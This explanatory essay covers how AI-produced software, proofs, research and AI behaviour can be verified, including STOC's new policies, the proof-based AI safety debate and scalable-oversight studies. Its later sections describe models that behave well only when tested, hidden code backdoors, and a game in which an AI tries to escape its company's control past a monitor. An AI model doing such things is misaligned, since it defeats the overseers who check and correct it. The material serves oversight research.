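For most software, the first condition to fail is having a specification. A sorting routine is an exception, because its correct output can be defined as the same items as its input, in order. An online shop has no such definition, so its developers have to decide what happens when, for example, a customer changes address after paying. They often discover the question only when a customer does it.

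*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes a way to keep people in charge of such decisions while AI agents write the code. The developers record every lasting decision that an agent relies on, and write a contract wherever the agent's work crosses from one part of the system to another. Automatic checks handle as much as possible. Agents may suggest changes to a decision or a contract, but an accountable person makes the final choice. The paper argues that human effort then goes into the few decisions rather than the many code changes.

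The approach is meant for software, but it resembles reading a circuit's contract instead of its RTL. It saves effort only while people rarely have to make decisions. An agent may raise no new questions when it rewrites one program a hundred times. It will raise many if it builds a hundred different programs, and people could again become the bottleneck, as they have in reviewing AI-designed hardware.

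### Mathematical proofs

A proof written for a proof assistant such as Lean comes closest to the adder. The theorem is the specification. A small program checks each step, so it doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof, and nobody has to read it to know that the theorem is true. The check depends on the physical world only in that the computer has to work. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means, which can require reading many definitions.

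Mathematicians mostly write proofs in ordinary prose, however, so expert readers have to do the checker's job. AI has given them much more to read. In *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* (2026), the computer scientist Uriel Feige writes that work done almost entirely by AI, and as good as papers at major theory conferences, is becoming more common.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027 because its organisers worried about the number of papers, their quality, and speakers who couldn't answer basic questions about their own results. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field.

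STOC's *Call for Papers* requires every listed author to be human and limits each person to five submissions. Authors must give their names, post the paper publicly and submit a 20- to 30-minute video explaining it. They may use AI in the research and writing if they disclose any substantial use. Reviewers may use AI too, but they remain responsible for their judgments.

STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides but require an author to give the talk on camera. The video can't correct an error or supply a missing proof. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

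The rules are partly about understanding, which a proof checker can't provide. Even if a perfect checker could confirm every theorem submitted to STOC, the organisers would still want authors who can explain why a result matters and what to try next. Someone buying an adder needs only correct sums, but mathematicians also want ideas they can use elsewhere.

The organisers call the policies experiments, and they will not announce their decisions on papers until February 2027. They had expected perhaps 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, compared with about 800 in each of the previous two years. STOC's public list shows 1,665. Watching every video once would take 555 to 833 hours, or six to eight hours for each of the 99 committee members, which is far less work than checking all the papers. But an author can rehearse an explanation with an AI's help, so a good talk is only moderate evidence that the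 author understands the proof, and weaker evidence that the proof is correct.

People can also learn to understand an AI's proof afterwards. OpenAI's AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous statement about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *Podcast about the Topic*, Aaronson describes how Dana Moshkovitz, an expert in the field, studied the proof with colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who proposed the conjecture. They also used the AI model GPT-6 Astra. Moshkovitz was soon giving whiteboard talks on the proof. Few of the other 2026 results will get that much attention from experts.

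### Scientific research

In science, verification usually fails for lack of an adequate model of the world. A claim such as "this drug lowers blood pressure" can be fairly precise, and another laboratory can test it independently. But no proof tool can settle it, because nobody has a complete mathematical description of the human body. Researchers have to rely on experiments as the final check, and experimental results are sometimes wrong.

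A large supply of AI-generated hypotheses can make this worse. Suppose scientists test 1,000 hypotheses, 100 of which are true, with experiments that detect 80% of real effects and report a false effect 5% of the time. They will get 80 true positives and 45 false ones, so 36% of their apparent discoveries will be wrong. If only 10 of the 1,000 are true, they will get 8 true positives and about 50 false ones, so 86% will be wrong. Trojan detectors raise mostly false alarms when trojans are rare for the same reason. Repeating the successful experiments would help a lot, provided the repetitions don't share a flaw with the originals.

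Some parts of a research project meet the conditions better. An independent program can recheck a statistical calculation, and a proof tool can check a derivation. Reddi and Tschand similarly recommend that hardware teams use AI first on limited tasks whose results are easy to validate, and keep traditional verification for critical parts. A research group could likewise leave the calculations to AI and have people look closely at how the data were collected. This would help only if the calculations were a large part of the work.

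### The behaviour of AI models

All four conditions hold only weakly when we check how an AI model behaves. The model itself is a list of numbers and a fixed procedure for multiplying and adding them, so a tool could prove some facts about it, such as that one output always stays below a limit. But nobody knows how to write "never deceives the user" as a constraint on those numbers, because whether a sentence deceives someone depends on what is true and on what that person already believes.

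Testers therefore have to sample. If a model behaves well in many randomly chosen conversations, they can put an upper bound on its failure rate, as with the floating-point adder. The bound holds only for conversations like the ones they sampled, and only if they would recognise a failure. It does not cover a user who searches for a request that makes the model misbehave.

A model might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. A hardware trojan can similarly stay hidden during testing, although a model could acquire such behaviour without anyone planting it. If developers use a similar model to grade the answers, both may make the same errors.

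### The dispute over proof-based AI safety

Some researchers want to let AI systems act only when the systems can prove that the action is safe, instead of judging a model's behaviour. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that this is the only way to guarantee control of an AI that is more capable than people. They build on proof-carrying code, from George Necula's 1998 thesis, in which a program comes with a proof that it meets a specification, and the computer can check the proof before running the program.

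Tegmark and Omohundro would extend this to physical machines, so that AI chips, drones and DNA synthesisers would not operate without a valid proof. AI systems would find the algorithms, write the code and construct the proofs, while people, with AI assistance, would control the specifications. Nobody would have to trust the AI that wrote a proof because the proof could be checked, just as engineers can check the invariants a model suggests.

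They don't expect the proven programs to be neural networks, which they think are too messy to verify. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a small example of an alternative. A neural network learned to add numbers, an automated tool extracted the network's algorithm as Python code, and the researchers used Dafny to prove that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly. The proof covers the extracted algorithm, so users get the guarantee only if they run that instead of the network. Addition also has an agreed definition, unlike most of what people ask chatbots to do.

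In 2024, David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others proposed a broader framework called guaranteed safe AI. It combines a mathematical model of how the AI affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the AI stays within that specification. The guarantee can be a limit on risk instead of absolute safety. For example, it might be that the chance of someone using a DNA sequence to cause harm is below a chosen bound.

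Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world where the dangers are. One of Dickson's examples is a system that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars. Engineers checked its design with a formal tool, which verified the system's internal logic but didn't show that the rover would land safely or that no transistor would fail. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis Dickson cites attributes only about 20% of the risk to programming and software failures.

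The objection is stronger for biology. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with a perfect simulator, scientists would need detailed measurements of a real body to start from. Dickson also points out that a proof about a machine is useful only while the user's machine matches the one in the proof, so someone has to keep inspecting the machine.

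Dickson accepted that AI would get better at finding proofs but doubted that it would help enough with specifications and models of the world, at least before superintelligence.

In the online discussion that followed, one participant cited chip design as evidence. Chip companies have spent thousands of engineer-years on verification, the participant wrote, but can formally verify only small parts of their designs and rely on random testing for the rest. Chips are also simpler than the real world, because designers can mostly treat them as ones and zeros.

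Omohundro replied that existing chip tools mostly search through states and can't use Lean's large libraries of theorems. Engineers must already have reasons to believe their chip works, so an AI that can prove theorems should be able to turn those reasons into a formal proof of the whole chip. He cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems as well as someone with a PhD by 2026.

That forecast was, if anything, too cautious, since AI has now proved the Unique Games Conjecture. AI has also greatly improved chip verification. Ding and colleagues' AFRA system proved most of a set of difficult properties, while a commercial tool without AI could prove few of them.

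Proofs of whole chips have come more slowly. AFRA worked on individual properties that engineers had written, and it left more than a third of them unproved. In Hickey's chip, only a small part of the logic came from the Lean work. Omohundro's argument also assumes that an engineer knows why the chip works. When an AI writes the RTL, there may be no such engineer, and another AI would have to work out the reasons from the design.

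Recent results support part of Dickson's view of specifications. The assertions that language models wrote for Wu and colleagues missed most of the planted bugs, but Li and colleagues' contracts were good enough for nearly all of their small benchmark circuits to pass the tests. AI can write useful specifications for simple, familiar hardware and will probably manage harder ones soon. Neither result shows that AI can define harm to a person or predict the effects of a virus.

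The two sides disagree less about ordinary infrastructure. Omohundro wrote in the discussion that the immediate aim was to protect software, cryptography and hardware from attack, and that engineers should design these systems so that proofs are possible. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* also supports using AI to build formally verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety. The chip evidence favours this narrower use of proofs. It gives little support to the claim that proofs could keep a general-purpose AI from causing any serious harm, because nobody has the specification or model of the world that such proofs would need.

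The participant who raised chip design also suggested adapting toggle coverage to AI models. Testers could try to make every neuron both active and inactive at least once. The hardware evidence is discouraging, because coverage feedback did not help two processor fuzzers find more planted bugs in the Encarsia experiment. Neuron coverage might still show that a set of tests was narrow. Omohundro replied that tests can limit the rate of ordinary errors but can't rule out the rare inputs that an attacker would look for.

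### Overseeing work without a formal specification

When nobody can write an exact specification, someone has to judge the work. Researchers have proposed several ways to help a judge who knows less than the AI.

| Method | How it works | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Two AIs argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge chooses | The judge can recognise the better argument |
| AI critic | A model points out faults in a piece of work | The critic notices the important faults and reports them |
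| Weak-to-strong supervision | A weaker model labels examples, and developers train a stronger one on them | The stronger model learns the intended rule instead of the labeller's mistakes |

Among ways of overseeing other AI work, an AI critic is the most like a chip verification tool, although this is only an analogy. An engineer can replay a tool's counterexample in simulation, and an author can often check a critic's specific complaint about a proof. STOC 2026 offered authors an optional automated review before they submitted their papers. A false complaint wastes some of the author's time, while a correct one can prevent an error from being published. If the critic finds nothing, the paper may still contain errors, just as a chip design that passes its tests may still contain bugs.

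In weak-to-strong supervision, the pattern of the labeller's errors matters more than their number. Suppose a weak model labels 10% of answers wrongly at random. A stronger model trained on those labels can't predict the errors, so it may learn the correct rule and outperform its supervisor. But if the weak model always approves confident answers on one subject, the stronger model can learn to give confident answers instead of correct ones. This is another case of shared errors, in which training passes the error from one model to the other.

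Debate has the most developed theory. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites mathematical guarantees for some forms of debate. It also cites later work on obfuscated arguments, which are so complicated that their flaws are hard to find. A judge may have the same trouble with such an argument as an engineer has with a million lines of RTL, because someone has to narrow the dispute to a point that can be checked.

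Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes as the AI under supervision becomes more capable. They had language models play four games, in each of which an overseer tried to stop an opponent:

- In Debate, two models argued for three rounds, and a judge without access to the source text chose an answer.
- In Mafia, five villagers tried to identify one hidden killer among the players.
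- In Backdoor Code, one model hid a fault in a Python program that still passed its tests, and another looked for it.
- In Wargames, a monitor tried to stop a fictional AI from escaping its company's control.

The researchers gave each model separate Elo ratings, the scores used in chess, for its skill as overseer and as opponent. If the overseer's rating in a game is G and the opponent's is H, the overseer's chance of winning is

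1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Equal ratings give 50%, and a 400-point disadvantage gives about 9%. The researchers then compared skill at each game with the models' general ability, as measured by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers.

General ability helped the two sides by different amounts. In Debate, better models were better judges but not noticeably better at winning as debaters. In Backdoor Code, ability helped the attacker more than the overseer, because stronger models were more likely to produce a fault that worked at all. They did not hide their faults better, and overseers caught the working ones about as often. Backdoor Code resembles the search for hardware trojans, but the paper doesn't make the comparison, and many of the planted faults were obvious to people.

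Engels and colleagues also studied oversight in steps. A trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of the next. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. In one of their examples, the final AI is 500 points above the first overseer in general ability, and 300 points above it in the game. Overseers have a 200-point advantage when general ability is equal, so with n equal steps the opponent leads by 500/n − 200 points at each one. The rating formula then gives these results:

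| Steps | Chance of success at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | 55% | 16% |
| 4 | 61% | 14% |

Two steps are best here, but they are barely better than one. More steps can help a great deal when the overseer has a larger advantage. The calculation treats the steps as independent, and Engels and colleagues note that real connections between steps could make errors grow or shrink.

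They then applied the same calculation to the four games, with a final AI 400 points above the first overseer in general ability. Even with the best number of steps, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. Debate's figure is much higher than the others, but a judge in that game would be right half the time by guessing.

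These are forecasts from fitted lines, because the experiments tested only single steps. The models are also old, and the researchers instructed them to misbehave rather than training them to. The exact percentages therefore matter less than the way the chances multiply. A hundred judgments that are each 99% reliable have only a 37% chance of all being right, if their errors are independent. But a derivation with a hundred correctly proved steps is no less reliable than one with a single step, which is why Li and colleagues could build a circuit from a contract in many small steps.

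*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* tries to give formal guarantees for AI agents that take a series of actions. It combines methods that make agents act cautiously with statistical methods called conformal methods. These typically use past cases with known answers to set a threshold that keeps the error rate on new cases below a chosen limit. The usual guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the old ones. That assumption could fail if an AI works on unfamiliar problems or changes its behaviour after passing tests.
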